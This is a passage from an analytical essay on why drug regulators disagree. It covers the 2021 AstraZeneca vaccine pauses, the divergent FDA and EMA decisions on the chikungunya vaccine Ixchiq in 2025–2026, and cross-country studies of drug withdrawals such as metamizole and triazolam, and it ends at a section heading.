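Jain and Lorgelly tested whether the pauses reduced vaccination. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in uptake over time in countries that paused with the change in countries that did not. This design assumes that uptake would have followed the same trend in both groups without the pauses, as it had before them. Their data covered 28 European countries, 19 of which had paused, over 15 weeks in early 2021, and they accounted for differences in vaccine supply.

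After the pauses, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower than it would have been on the comparison countries' trend, and the share with both doses was 1.49 points lower. The share of the whole population with a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine was 0.56 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This finding is less reassuring than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.86 implies a 95% confidence interval for first doses from roughly 6 points lower to 6 points higher, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Only about 9% of people in the EU had received a dose by mid-March. When vaccines are that scarce, someone else can take a dose that one person refuses, so growing reluctance need not reduce the number of people vaccinated. People in countries that kept using the vaccine also heard about the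 pauses in neighbouring countries, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. The study also left out Denmark and Norway, where the pause became permanent.

Surveys of people's intentions found a modest effect. Agosti and colleagues used survey answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in the EU and the UK, recruited mainly through Facebook. After 16 March, the share who thought they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by about 5 percentage points more in countries that had paused than in the others (interval 3 to 8). *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) compared answers week by week instead, which avoids assuming that neighbouring countries were unaffected. It found a rise of 4 points in the week after the pauses, which soon faded and was concentrated among people with little trust in science. The two papers probably drew on the same survey,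 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate data.

*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) reports a much larger figure, from an online survey of 696 people in Luxembourg and nearby regions. It compares people who answered shortly before the EMA's press conference on 18 March with people who answered shortly after it. The share willing to be vaccinated jumped by almost 50 percentage points, from about a third to over 80%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the jump was due to the announcement and the restarts that immediately followed.

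The direction of this result is believable, but the effect is too large to be. The main estimates rest on about 130 people who answered near the cut-off, and the interval in the simplest version runs from 14 to 93 points. A jump of 50 points would also require an earlier collapse of about the same size. Nothing like that happened in Germany, where a Forsa poll during the pause found 71% willing to be vaccinated, two points lower than at the start of March.

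Trust in the AstraZeneca vaccine fell more than trust in vaccination in general. In February, 43% of people polled by YouGov in Germany, France, Italy and Spain thought the vaccine unsafe, and three weeks later that share had risen by 18 percentage points, according to Agosti and colleagues. It is not possible to tell from the poll how much of the change was due to the pauses and how much to the news about clots.

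Faranda and colleagues estimated how many more people would die of COVID-19 if vaccination stopped entirely. They used a standard epidemic model, in which people move from being susceptible to being exposed, infected and then recovered, and ran it 1,000 times with vaccination and 1,000 times without. In the model, stopping vaccination led to 9,000 additional deaths in Italy (plus or minus 3,000) and 1,200 in France (plus or minus 400). Most of the difference between the countries comes from the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The researchers set it at 1.16 for Italy, where the epidemic was growing, and 1.02 for France.

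They compared these deaths with a worst case in which the vaccine caused six clots per million doses, all of them fatal. At 100,000 doses a day for 500 days, that comes to 300 deaths in each country. They concluded that stopping would cause at least ten times as many deaths as it prevented. Their figures support this for Italy, but the worst-case ratio for France is only four to one.

These numbers do not measure the harm from the actual pauses. The model assumes that no other vaccine exists, that the one vaccine is 59% effective, and that the halt lasts 500 days. In reality, the typical pause lasted about a week, and AstraZeneca was due to supply only about a fifth of the EU's doses in the following quarter. Shorter halts in the model led to fewer deaths, and vaccinating at double speed afterwards cut the loss of life by about half.

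None of these studies covers the effects outside Europe. Some African countries delayed their programmes because of the European concerns, according to Axios' *EU regulator finds "possible" link between AstraZeneca vaccine and rare blood clots* (2021). The vaccine was central to COVAX, the international scheme for supplying poorer countries, and many of those countries could not easily afford or store a different vaccine.

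### The April finding and the age limits

On 7 April the EMA concluded that the vaccine was possibly linked to the unusual clots with low platelets and listed them as a very rare side effect. By then the PRAC had reviewed 62 cases of clots in the veins draining the brain and 24 in the veins of the abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million recipients in the European Economic Area and the UK. These figures appear in a copy of the EMA's statement from the Cyprus Press and Information Office (2021).

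The countries that took the rare clots seriously were closer to the truth about causation than the EMA was on 11 March, when it saw "no indication" that the vaccine was responsible. The EMA's statement was correct about clots in general, but the relevant question was whether the vaccine caused the rare ones. The EMA quickly corrected itself, and by 18 March it called a causal link possible. Denmark and Germany had not claimed to know the cause either.

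The 86 cases amount to about one in 290,000 recipients, and the deaths to one in 1.4 million. The true risk was probably higher, especially for younger people. The EMA had reviewed only 18 cases of brain clots by 16 March but had 62 by 22 March, so doctors were evidently still finding or reporting cases. The product information gives the frequency as under one in 10,000 (European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021)), which is the label's category for very rare side effects and only an upper limit.

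The EMA did not recommend an age limit. A week earlier it had said it could not identify age as a specific risk factor, even though its own March figures showed an excess of cases only in younger people. The effect of age was hard to judge partly because some countries had mainly given the vaccine to younger people, who would then account for many of the cases whatever their individual risk. The EMA left national authorities to weigh the state of the pandemic in their own countries.

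Portugal, which held the EU presidency, had told health ministers that the finding would require a coordinated response, according to The Jerusalem Post, but countries reached different decisions. Of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study, 12 introduced their own age limits. Sweden, Finland and Iceland reserved the vaccine for older people. Belgium, which had not paused its use in March, also restricted it. Britain had not paused its use either, but its vaccination committee now advised offering healthy people aged 18 to 30 a different vaccine where one was available (Fortune, 2021).

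Denmark dropped the vaccine altogether in April. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* cites the possible link to the clots, an epidemic that was under control, and the availability of other vaccines. The decision delayed full vaccination by about three weeks, until mid-August, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine*.

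### Benefits and risks at the infection rates of the time

A rough calculation shows why the EMA wanted vaccination to continue. In January, the countries that later paused reported an average of 350 new cases per million people a day. If 1.5% of those patients died, as Faranda and colleagues assumed, that is about 5 deaths per million people a day, and a vaccine that was 59% effective would prevent about 3 of them. Reported clot deaths totalled 0.7 per million recipients. For an average recipient, one day of protection therefore prevented more deaths than the vaccine caused. Even if doctors had reported only a tenth of the clot deaths, three days of protection would have prevented more deaths than the clots caused.

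The EMA was right in March about the benefit-risk balance for most people, especially in countries such as Italy where infections were rising. The pauses stopped vaccination for older people, who had the most to gain. In Germany, the over-60s were due to be vaccinated next, just as the virologist Christian Drosten was warning of a resurgence by Easter. When Germany paused, the EMA's findings were only three days away.

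The balance between benefit and risk is much closer for young adults. If their risk of dying from COVID-19 is a hundredth of the average, the vaccine must protect them for about 23 days to offset 0.7 clot deaths per million, or for nearly four months if clots are five times as common at their age. National age limits were therefore a reasonable response to the evidence, and the governments that set them arguably used the EMA's data better than the EMA did.

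Denmark's permanent stop makes sense on the same reasoning, at least for younger people. The threshold rule counts the benefit lost by withdrawing the vaccine, which is only a few weeks of earlier protection if another vaccine is on its way. If infections were a tenth as common as in the January figures, vaccinating three weeks sooner would prevent about 0.07 deaths per million young adults, far fewer than the clots might cause. It would still prevent about 6 deaths per million average recipients, so the case for withholding the vaccine from older Danes depended on their getting another one soon. In May, the Danish Health Authority's *The Danish COVID-19 vaccine rollout continues without the COVID-19 vaccine from Johnson & Johnson* announced that Denmark would drop that vaccine too, for much the same reasons.

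## Ixchiq: suspended in the United States and kept in Europe in 2025

In the four earlier cases, the halts began in Europe, but the FDA acted alone in suspending the licence for Ixchiq, a vaccine against the chikungunya virus, on 22 August 2025. Four weeks earlier, the EMA had agreed to lift its own limit on the vaccine's use in older people.

### A live vaccine licensed on antibody levels

Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which causes fever and severe joint pain. Most people recover within a week or two, but the pain can last for months or years. Few patients die. In the 2025 outbreak on La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, about one patient in 2,600 died, according to EMA's *Assessment report* (2025), the safety committee's full review of the vaccine. Newborns and people over 65 are the most likely to become severely ill.

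Valneva, a French company, makes Ixchiq from a weakened live form of the chikungunya virus. It multiplies briefly in the body and can cause a milder version of the disease. In the trials, 12% of participants had a fever with at least one other symptom of chikungunya, and 1.8% had a severe symptom.

The FDA approved Ixchiq in November 2023, and the EU followed in June 2024. Neither had a trial showing that the vaccine prevents disease, because outbreaks are too short and unpredictable to plan one around. Valneva instead measured antibodies that neutralise the virus, and 98.9% of vaccinated participants had reached the target level after four weeks. The FDA used its accelerated approval route, which accepts indirect measures like this on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. By mid-2025 the confirmatory trials had not started.

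The trials could not show much about rare harms in older people either, because only 346 of the 3,610 participants were 65 or over. Doctors later reported serious reactions at a rate of one in 738 older people. At that rate, there was about a 60% chance that none of the 346 would have one.

### From matching limits to a suspension

The first warnings came from six serious cases in American travellers, all men aged 67 to 86, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) presented in April 2025. That month La Réunion began a vaccination campaign aimed first at older people with chronic illnesses. Two 84-year-old men there soon developed severe brain illness, and one died. Tests found the vaccine virus in both, according to EMA's *PRAC assessment report on temporary measures* (2025).

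France stopped giving Ixchiq to people aged 65 and over. On 7 May the EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, recommended the same limit for the whole EU while it reviewed the vaccine. Two days later the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over.

Both agencies then relaxed their limits. On 24 July the EMA's human medicines committee agreed to lift the European limit, but advised doctors to give the vaccine only to people at significant risk of infection, and only after weighing each person's benefits and risks (EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025)). On 6 August the FDA ended its pause too. The new American label advised most travellers against the vaccine and warned of a possible higher risk for people aged 65 and over with chronic conditions (Fierce Pharma's *FDA tightens label of Valneva's chikungunya vaccine, lifts pause in older adults*).

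For 16 days the two agencies had nearly the same policy. On 21 August the FDA asked Valneva to voluntarily stop distributing the vaccine, but the company did not agree. The next day the FDA suspended the licence under 21 CFR 601.6, the fast procedure for biologics. *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, a memorandum by Prasad, the head of the agency's centre for biologics, gives the reasons.

### The cases each agency had

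Each agency started from 28 serious cases, including three deaths, but the two lists were not identical. The EMA used reports in the European database up to 25 May, while the FDA used reports up to 16 July in VAERS, the American database of spontaneous reports on vaccines. Only the European list included a 34-year-old man who had fainted right after the injection. The EMA found five more cases by the end of June, before the PRAC finished its review.

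Both agencies listed the same three deaths. Both thought the vaccine had probably killed an 84-year-old man, because laboratories had found the vaccine virus in the fluid around his brain. The other two men, aged 77 and 88, were already seriously ill and died of pneumonia after inhaling food or fluid. The EMA rated the vaccine as a possible cause of those two deaths. Across all 28 of its cases, it rated the link as probable in seven and possible in 19.

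The FDA's case for suspension depended on four foreign reports that it had not considered before the label change.

| Patient | Onset after vaccination | Main symptoms | Report reached VAERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 82, chronic bronchitis | 1 day | Joint and muscle pain, weakness | 21 July |
| Man, 72, diabetes and an earlier mini-stroke | 23 days | Vertigo, numbness, tingling | 21 July |
| Man, 55, high blood pressure | 4 days | Fever, headache, joint pain, sensitivity to light | 29 July |
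| Woman, 70 | 2 days | Joint pain, fever | 11 August |

Three of the four reports had reached the database before 6 August. The FDA had based the new label on data up to 16 July, and reports take time to process, so its staff found these only when they searched again by hand on 15 August.

### Whether four reports can justify the change

Prasad relied mainly on the 55-year-old, whose symptoms suggested meningitis or encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain's lining or the brain itself. The August label had linked the danger to old age and chronic illness, so doctors could hope to avoid it by choosing patients carefully. But this man was middle-aged and had no condition more serious than high blood pressure. He was the seventh person under 65 to have a serious adverse event reported, and six of the seven, including him, had an illness resembling chikungunya. Prasad concluded that the reaction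 was hard to predict and could occur at any age covered by the licence.

He added that tests had found the vaccine virus in five patients, which made it nearly certain that the vaccine had caused their illness. By contrast, the vaccine's benefit was only assumed, because nobody had shown that it prevented disease. In its letter to Valneva, the FDA (2025) gave the legal ground that the vaccine was not safe for "all of its intended uses", so the agency did not have to show that it was unsafe for everyone.

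The argument about age is weaker than it looks, because the FDA already had six reports in people under 65 when it approved the label. One, in its database since May, concerned a 48-year-old man with no recorded illness who developed fever, fatigue and joint pain. The EMA knew of eight cases under 65 before it lifted its limit, including the man who fainted. The 55-year-old's case was new because it involved possible inflammation of the brain in a fairly healthy person of his age. The FDA had no virus test for him, and he was recovering by 20 August. The five patients with confirmed vaccine virus were all 82 or older.

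The European files contained a test result that would have helped Prasad. He wrote that nobody under 65 was reported to have had a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. But the EMA's May report lists a 64-year-old French traveller, apparently the same man as one on the FDA's list, whose blood and urine tested positive for chikungunya. The result did not show whether he had the vaccine virus or had caught the wild virus on his trip.

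The four reports raised the reported rate only slightly, though a small increase can change a decision that was already close. Using the same estimate of doses, the rate rose from 18 to 21 per 100,000 doses in people under 65, and from 119 to 136 in older people.

Valneva replied that the four cases resembled those already known from trials and earlier reports, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*. The company could fairly say that the cases showed nothing new, but a repeated pattern also makes it less likely that they were coincidental.

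### The FDA's calculation

Prasad supported the decision with an estimate by FDA analysts for 100,000 people vaccinated before visiting a place with an outbreak like La Réunion's. The analysts compared the hospital stays that the vaccine would prevent with the serious events it would cause, assuming that it prevents 97% of disease. The last column below replaces their figures for harm with the rates of reported events in the same memorandum, which were 7 in 32,949 doses for people under 65 and 1 in 738 for older people.

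| Stay and age | Hospital stays prevented | Serious events, FDA analysis | Serious events, reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks, 12 to 64 | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Up to 4 weeks, 65 and over | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 6 months, 12 to 64 | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 6 months, 65 and over | 220 | 250 | 136 |

With the FDA's figures, the vaccine does more harm than good in every row. With the reported rates, it does more good than harm for a six-month stay in both age groups, but still does net harm for a short trip.

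Prasad attributed the figures of 485 and 250 to an analysis from July 2025 but did not explain how the analysts derived them. They can't be the reported rates, because 485 is 23 times the reported rate for younger people. The risk for younger people is also nearly twice that for older people in these figures, but less than a sixth of it in the reports. The analysts may have used data from La Réunion alone. Only about 500 people under 65, not counting health workers, had been vaccinated there, so two or three reports would give a rate of 400 to 600 per 100,000. This is a guess, but it would explain why the figure for younger people is so high and why it exceeds the figure for older people.

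The reported rates have the opposite weakness, because doctors don't report every case. The six-month result would turn negative again if they reported fewer than about half of the serious events in younger people, or fewer than about 62% in older people. It would also turn negative if the vaccine prevented less than about 50% of disease in younger people, or less than about 60% in older people. However, some of the reported events may have been coincidences, and 11 of the 32 patients did not go to hospital, so comparing serious events with hospital stays overstates the harm somewhat. The table also leaves out lasting joint pain, which is much more common than a hospital stay.

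The calculation is a good reason to withhold the vaccine from people on short trips, which the August label had already largely done. It doesn't settle whether people who will spend months in an outbreak should get it.

The July analysis also does not explain why the FDA changed its mind in August, because the agency already had it when it approved the new label on 6 August. If officials believed the figure of 485, they had reason to suspend the vaccine that day, and if they did not believe it, four more reports were weak grounds for suspending it two weeks later.

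The two decisions came under different heads of the centre for biologics. Prasad became head in May 2025, left at the end of July and returned in August. George Tidmarsh was acting director in between, when the centre approved the new label. On 14 August the director's office asked for the search that turned up the four reports. News.at's *Valneva*, an Austrian news report, mentions the suspension together with the Trump administration's critical line on vaccines. If Prasad judged the existing evidence more strictly than Tidmarsh had, that would explain the timing better than the four reports do, though none of this proves a motive.

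### Travellers and islanders

The two agencies were also deciding for different people. Americans took Ixchiq mainly for travel, and by 5 August the CDC had recorded only 46 chikungunya cases in the United States that year, all linked to travel. The EU's licence covered both travellers and residents of La Réunion, who could not avoid the outbreak by cancelling a trip. Doctors there had confirmed more than 44,000 cases by late April.

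The risk differed as well as the benefit. The FDA's case list and Valneva's dose estimates allow separate rates to be calculated for the United States and the rest of the world.

| Age | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1 report in 19,469 doses (5 per 100,000) | 6 reports in 13,480 doses (45 per 100,000) |
| 65 and over | 6 reports in 3,435 doses (175 per 100,000) | 19 reports in 15,010 doses (127 per 100,000) |

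Among people under 65, the reported rate was about nine times as high outside the United States. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50. The most likely reason is a difference in people's health. The EMA noted that people with severe chronic conditions are probably rare among travellers, whereas La Réunion's campaign sought them out. Doctors on the island may also have reported more cases because they were looking for them, and some patients may have had the wild virus, since laboratories did not test everyone.

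If the American rate is right, the vaccine's benefits and risks look roughly balanced for a younger American even on a four-week trip to an outbreak, with 7 hospital stays prevented against 5 serious events. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on one report, but the comparison shows how much the answer depends on which countries' reports the regulator counts. Six of the seven reports behind the FDA's concern about younger adults came from abroad.

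The EMA gave a different reason for lifting its limit on older people. It said they have the most to gain from a vaccine because they are the most likely to be hospitalized or die if they catch chikungunya. The FDA's table supports this. For a six-month stay, vaccination prevents 220 hospitalizations per 100,000 older people, compared with 41 per 100,000 younger people. But while the benefit is about five times as high for older people, the reported risk is about six times as high, so the greater benefit isn't enough to show that they should get the vaccine.

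The PRAC concluded that the risk varies with a person's health, so doctors should decide case by case. This is sensible if doctors can tell who is in danger, but the committee said it had found no clear pattern of illnesses or medicines that predicted a bad reaction. Frail people are also the most likely to be harmed by the wild virus.

The reports from La Réunion also pose a difficulty for the EMA. By early May, about 2,650 islanders aged 65 or over had been vaccinated, and eight of them had had serious adverse events. That is about 300 per 100,000, more than the 220 hospital stays the vaccine would prevent over six months. With only eight cases, the true rate could easily be half as high, and the wild virus may have caused some of them. Still, the balance of benefit and risk may have been worst in the group the EMA most wanted to protect.

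The EMA did not make its own estimate. It rejected Valneva's model because of problems with the data and assumptions, and asked for a new one within a year. It cited a published model of an outbreak in Paraguay. Assuming the vaccine prevents 75% of disease, 2.2 million doses would have prevented 73 deaths and 17,100 cases of lasting illness in that outbreak, or about 3 deaths and 780 cases per 100,000 doses. In a second model, the vaccine prevented 0.34 deaths per 100,000 doses. Neither model covered older people separately. The committee's conclusion that the benefits outweighed the risks was therefore a judgment that others could not check against a calculation.

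### What has happened since August 2025

The American suspension became permanent within five months. Valneva contested the suspension, but in January 2026 the FDA also blocked clinical trials under the vaccine's American trial application while it investigated a new case abroad, in which a younger adult fell seriously ill after receiving three vaccines at once, including Ixchiq. Valneva (2026) thought a link to Ixchiq plausible but unproven, and withdrew its American licence and trial application. Fierce Pharma's *Valneva withdraws chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq from US amid new FDA investigation* reports a spokesperson saying that the decision was permanent.

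On 29 January the FDA revoked the licence at Valneva's request and released the company from its required studies, according to FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026). These included a randomised trial of whether the vaccine works and a safety study of at least 10,000 vaccinated people. The FDA had objected that the vaccine's benefit was unconfirmed, but it could no longer require Valneva to confirm it. The EMA still could, because a randomised trial is a condition of the European licence.

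| Territory | Status by November 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Revoked at Valneva's request, January 2026 | Not available |
| European Union | Licensed from age 12 | Only for people at high risk of infection |
| United Kingdom | Withdrawn by the MHRA, October 2026 | Not available |
| Canada | Licensed from age 12 | Expert committee advises against use from age 65 |
| Brazil | Licensed for ages 18 to 59 | Upper age limit |

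In July 2026, the EU tightened its advice with a letter to doctors restricting the vaccine to people at high risk of infection (Irish regulator HPRA, *IXCHIQ (Chikungunya vaccine (live))*, 2026). The vaccine is still licensed in Canada, but CATMAT, the committee that advises on travel medicine, recommends against it for anyone aged 65 or over.

Britain's MHRA barred use of the vaccine in people aged 65 and over in June 2025. In February 2026 it limited the vaccine to people aged 18 to 59 and excluded anyone with high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease (MHRA (2026)). Those rules would have excluded the 55-year-old in the FDA's memorandum.

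In October 2026 the MHRA withdrew the licence altogether. The British vaccination committee JCVI's *Chikungunya vaccine in UK travellers* dates the withdrawal to 20 October, although Valneva had announced it on 7 October. The committee cites serious events in older adults, whom the MHRA had already excluded. Valneva (2026) stated that the decision was based on old data, with no new safety signal. The company disagreed but did not appeal, because British sales were tiny.

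Britain has no local transmission, so like the United States it was deciding only for people who could choose whether to travel. Both countries also had another vaccine, Vimkunya, which contains no live virus. That made Ixchiq easier to give up, although Prasad did not mention Vimkunya in his memorandum. Vimkunya may protect older people less well, since the share of them with an antibody response fell from 87% after three weeks to 76% after six months. For Ixchiq, RTTNews' *Valneva Reports Five-Year Antibody Persistence For Chikungunya Vaccine IXCHIQ* (2026) gives 94% after five years, with similar results in older people, but the trials defined a response differently. Canada also vaccinates mainly travellers, but it has kept the licence.

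The most useful new evidence is coming from Brazil, where the virus circulates. A campaign there vaccinated nearly 80,000 adults between February and October 2026. By early October it had reached more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59, and Valneva reported no new safety concerns but did not give a count of serious events. Among 61,000 people, the FDA's rate of 485 per 100,000 would mean about 300 serious events, and the reported rate about 13.

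## How often regulators split, across many drugs

The five splits from troglitazone to Ixchiq are all known disagreements, so they can't show how common disagreement is. To measure that, researchers would need a list of medicines that two regulators had both licensed, with the safety evidence each regulator held and what it did. None of the large studies has such a list. They count withdrawals, and a drug can be on sale in one country but not another for reasons unrelated to how regulators read the evidence. The second country may never have licensed it, or the company may have stopped selling it there because it sold badly.

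### Withdrawals around the world

The largest sample is the 462 withdrawn products that Onakpoya and colleagues traced. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and journals, and left out 75 products that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. Only 43 of the 462 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country and the remaining 240 in two or more.

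| Continent | Countries | Products withdrawn in at least one country |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 63 |
| Asia | 46 | 150 |
| Australasia and Oceania | 11 | 32 |
| Europe | 50 | 309 |
| North America | 23 | 134 |
| South America | 12 | 65 |

The table leaves out the 43 worldwide withdrawals. It counts a product for a continent if even one country there withdrew it, so its totals are a poor guide to how many products a typical country withdrew. Africa's low total is probably due more to weak regulators not hearing of harms than to regulators weighing the evidence and deciding to keep the drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that 39% of African countries lack adequate regulatory capacity.

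A drug can stay on sale in some countries even after others have withdrawn it because of deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 products for which at least one country had given deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Of these, 26 (27%) were withdrawn in every country that had sold them. At least 16 stayed on sale somewhere even though two or more other countries had withdrawn them.

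The gap between 27% and 9% suggests that countries agree more often when the harm is grave. If all 26 products are also among the 43 in the larger sample, only 17 of that sample's other 367 products (5%) were withdrawn everywhere. This fits the threshold rule, under which regulators should disagree less as the harm becomes clearer and larger. But the comparison is rough, because a drug only ever sold in two countries can be withdrawn worldwide much more easily than one sold in 80.

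### Metamizole

Metamizole, also called dipyrone, is a painkiller that in rare cases destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. The first recorded death was in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until 1974, when Norway and Sweden did. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. India stopped sales only shortly before Onakpoya and colleagues published their study of deaths, and other countries kept the drug but changed its label.

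The number of disagreements over metamizole therefore depends on the year. In 1975 Norway and Sweden agreed, but differed from the rest of the world. They differed from each other in 1996 and agreed again by 2000. Both of these studies recorded only the date of the first withdrawal, so they missed Sweden's four years of renewed sales.

Onakpoya and colleagues mention a disputed claim that the reaction is more common in some countries than in others. If that is true, two regulators could reach opposite decisions and both be right about their own patients. But the claim is hard to check because the reaction is so rare. Suppose the drug causes it in one user in 20,000 everywhere, and two countries have 100,000 users each. Each country should expect five cases, but by chance one could easily see two and the other eight. The second country would appear to have four times the risk. Differences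 between populations also can't explain why Sweden reversed its decision twice, since its patients were much the same throughout.

### The missing count of approvals

Rawson (2016), in *Drug Safety*, objected that counts of withdrawals mean little without counts of approvals. In the larger sample, about 40% of the 263 drugs introduced after 1961 came off the market in only one country. Nobody knows how many of those had been sold anywhere else. Onakpoya and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on where the drugs had been approved.

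Rawson also pointed out that 187 of the 462 products dated from before 1961, and 23 from before 1900. These 187 products reached patients before the thalidomide disaster led many countries to set up proper drug monitoring, so their history is weak evidence of how regulators behave now. In the developed countries where researchers have counted both approvals and withdrawals, about 2% of approved drugs later come off the market for safety reasons. That share has been steady since the 1960s, apart from a recent decline.

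The objection is sound, so the 39% figure is almost useless as a measure of disagreement. It applies less to the 16 products linked to deaths, because those were certainly on sale in some countries after others had withdrawn them.

### Britain and the United States, 1971 to 2004

Researchers who compare only two countries can find out what happened to each drug in both. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, asked why Britain had withdrawn over twice as many new prescription drugs on safety grounds as the United States between 1971 and 1992. They interviewed regulators and industry scientists and used regulatory records that no outsider had seen. They tested five hypotheses, each of which, if true, should show up differently in the records.

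| Hypothesis | What the records should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| Britain simply approved more drugs | Both countries withdrew a similar share of the drugs they approved |
| Companies took their less safe drugs to Britain first | Companies applied early in Britain for the drugs that later failed |
| British regulators were better at spotting problems after approval | Drugs on sale in both countries came off the British market first, or only there |
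| The FDA was slow, so it could learn from problems in Europe | The harm emerged in Europe while the American application was still pending |
| The FDA's review was stricter | The FDA's own review kept the drug out |

Abraham and Davis concluded that stricter American review was the main explanation. It took longer than British review but kept out unsafe drugs that British patients were taking. In a separate study of anti-inflammatory painkillers, they looked at products that the FDA had refused on safety grounds but Britain had licensed and later withdrew on the same grounds.

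If they are right, most of the gap between the two countries did not come from splits. Only greater British vigilance would have produced many splits, because only that hypothesis is mainly about drugs sold in both countries. The two regulators ended up agreeing about the painkillers, but the FDA reached its view before anyone in the United States had taken them.

Strict reviews are hard to distinguish from slow ones, because a regulator that takes two years longer also has two more years to learn of safety problems abroad. The samples are also small. Onakpoya and colleagues report that the comparison covered 26 products, and that an earlier study of 24 products had suggested a consistent pattern in British and American withdrawals between 1964 and 1983.

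The pattern changed after 1992, according to *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020), which compares the earlier period with 1993 to 2004. American safety withdrawals rose sharply, and the FDA left on the American market many more of the drugs that Britain had withdrawn. Troglitazone fits this description. Both countries had licensed these drugs, unlike most of those behind the earlier gap, so many of these differences are probably splits.

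The 2020 paper attributes the change to political reforms that made the FDA more permissive in how it interpreted warning signs and weighed them against benefits. It presents this as support for corporate bias theory, which holds that regulators tend to favour drug companies because the industry has closer access to government than patients do. It calls for both countries to return to the American approach of 1971 to 1992.

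Rawson's figures, however, suggest that about 2% of approved drugs are withdrawn whatever the decade. If so, a rise in American withdrawals may mean only that the FDA was approving more drugs. Rawson also notes that a harm may be discovered first in the country that reviews the drug first. Once American reviews became faster, Americans would have been the first to take more new drugs, and the FDA would have had to withdraw some that it could previously have rejected after seeing problems in Europe.

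Neither argument explains why the FDA kept drugs that Britain had already withdrawn. The FDA may have been more permissive, or it may have taken a different view of how much American patients needed the drugs, as with troglitazone. The evidence that the pattern changed is stronger than the evidence that corporate bias caused the change.

### Triazolam, 1991 to 1993

The best-documented dispute in this line of research concerns triazolam, a sleeping pill that Upjohn sold as Halcion. In 1979 a Dutch doctor linked it to depression, memory loss, hallucinations and anxiety. A US court case later exposed errors in Upjohn's report of one trial, according to *Sleeping pill ban 'a surprise'* (Hall, 1993). Britain suspended the drug's licences in October 1991 because of psychiatric reactions, including depression. Norway and Finland soon withdrew the drug too, according to Pink Sheet. The FDA kept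 it on sale with a new label that recommended lower doses and shorter treatment.

The trials gave the British decision little support. At the FDA's request, the Institute of Medicine, an American expert body, reanalysed Upjohn's data. Across 79 trials counted in its report, *Halcion* (1997), 2.5% of about 4,000 people on triazolam reported depression, compared with 3.8% on placebo and 3.6% on flurazepam, a related sleeping pill. The institute's committee concluded that triazolam was about as safe as placebo when taken at the recommended doses for up to a week.

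The committee found more cause for concern in trials where people took high doses for about three months. In those trials, 11 of 119 people on triazolam (9.2%) had memory problems, compared with 1 of 97 on flurazepam. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 100, but the committee looked at dozens of comparisons, so one such gap could well have arisen by luck.

British experts did not agree with each other either. When Britain revoked the licences in June 1993, the health minister Brian Mawhinney told Parliament that three bodies had heard Upjohn's case and given conflicting advice. Two wanted to revoke the licences for the 0.25 mg tablet but disagreed about the 0.125 mg one. The third, a specially appointed panel, thought the benefits outweighed the risks for both. The government revoked all the licences after considering limits on dose, duration and availability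 and deciding they would not protect patients enough "in normal use".

The FDA, by contrast, called the drug safe and effective when used as directed. Its advisers later supported the Institute of Medicine's conclusion but also said patients were clearly taking the drug for longer than recommended, according to The Pharma Letter's *More studies needed for P&U's Halcion*. So the two countries disagreed partly about whether to judge the drug as the label directed or as patients actually used it. The same question came up over liver tests for troglitazone and prescribing limits for rosiglitazone.

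Abraham and Sheppard (1999), in *Complacent and Conflicting Scientific Expertise in British and American Drug Regulation*, put more weight on social and political causes. They name six, including how far each regulator trusted the company, which data its staff selected, and experts' conflicts of interest. Because they studied only one drug, they cannot show which of the six mattered most. They also argue that both agencies were complacent by standards the agencies later accepted.

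Triazolam fits poorly with the broader account of the two countries. The FDA was supposedly still the stricter regulator in 1991, yet it kept the drug on the market while Britain banned it. Being strict about licensing new drugs evidently did not guarantee being strict about drugs already on sale.

### Safety warnings in four EU countries

Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, avoided the problem of missing approvals by starting from 185 new medicines that all had EU-wide licences. They searched the French, Dutch, Spanish and British regulators' websites for safety letters to doctors and withdrawal notices. At least one regulator had posted a letter or notice for 53 of the medicines, but all four had done so for only 17.

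Most of this disagreement comes from Spain, which posted notices on only 21 of the 53 medicines, while France, the Netherlands and Britain each covered between 44 and 50. The published totals imply that at least 38 medicines were covered by all three of those countries. The regulators agreed less on individual warnings. All four posted only 20 of the 95 letters and withdrawal notices, although when at least two posted the same one, the typical gap between the first and the last was 13 days.

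Five of the 185 medicines came off the market. All four regulators announced three of the withdrawals. Three regulators announced the withdrawal of a fourth drug, which was not sold in France. Only France and Britain announced the withdrawal of the fifth, the sepsis drug Xigris. Because Xigris had an EU-wide licence, the Dutch and Spanish regulators more likely failed to post a notice than chose to keep the drug on the market. The study therefore found inconsistent communication but no clear split over a withdrawal.

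### Drugs withdrawn in the United States and sold elsewhere

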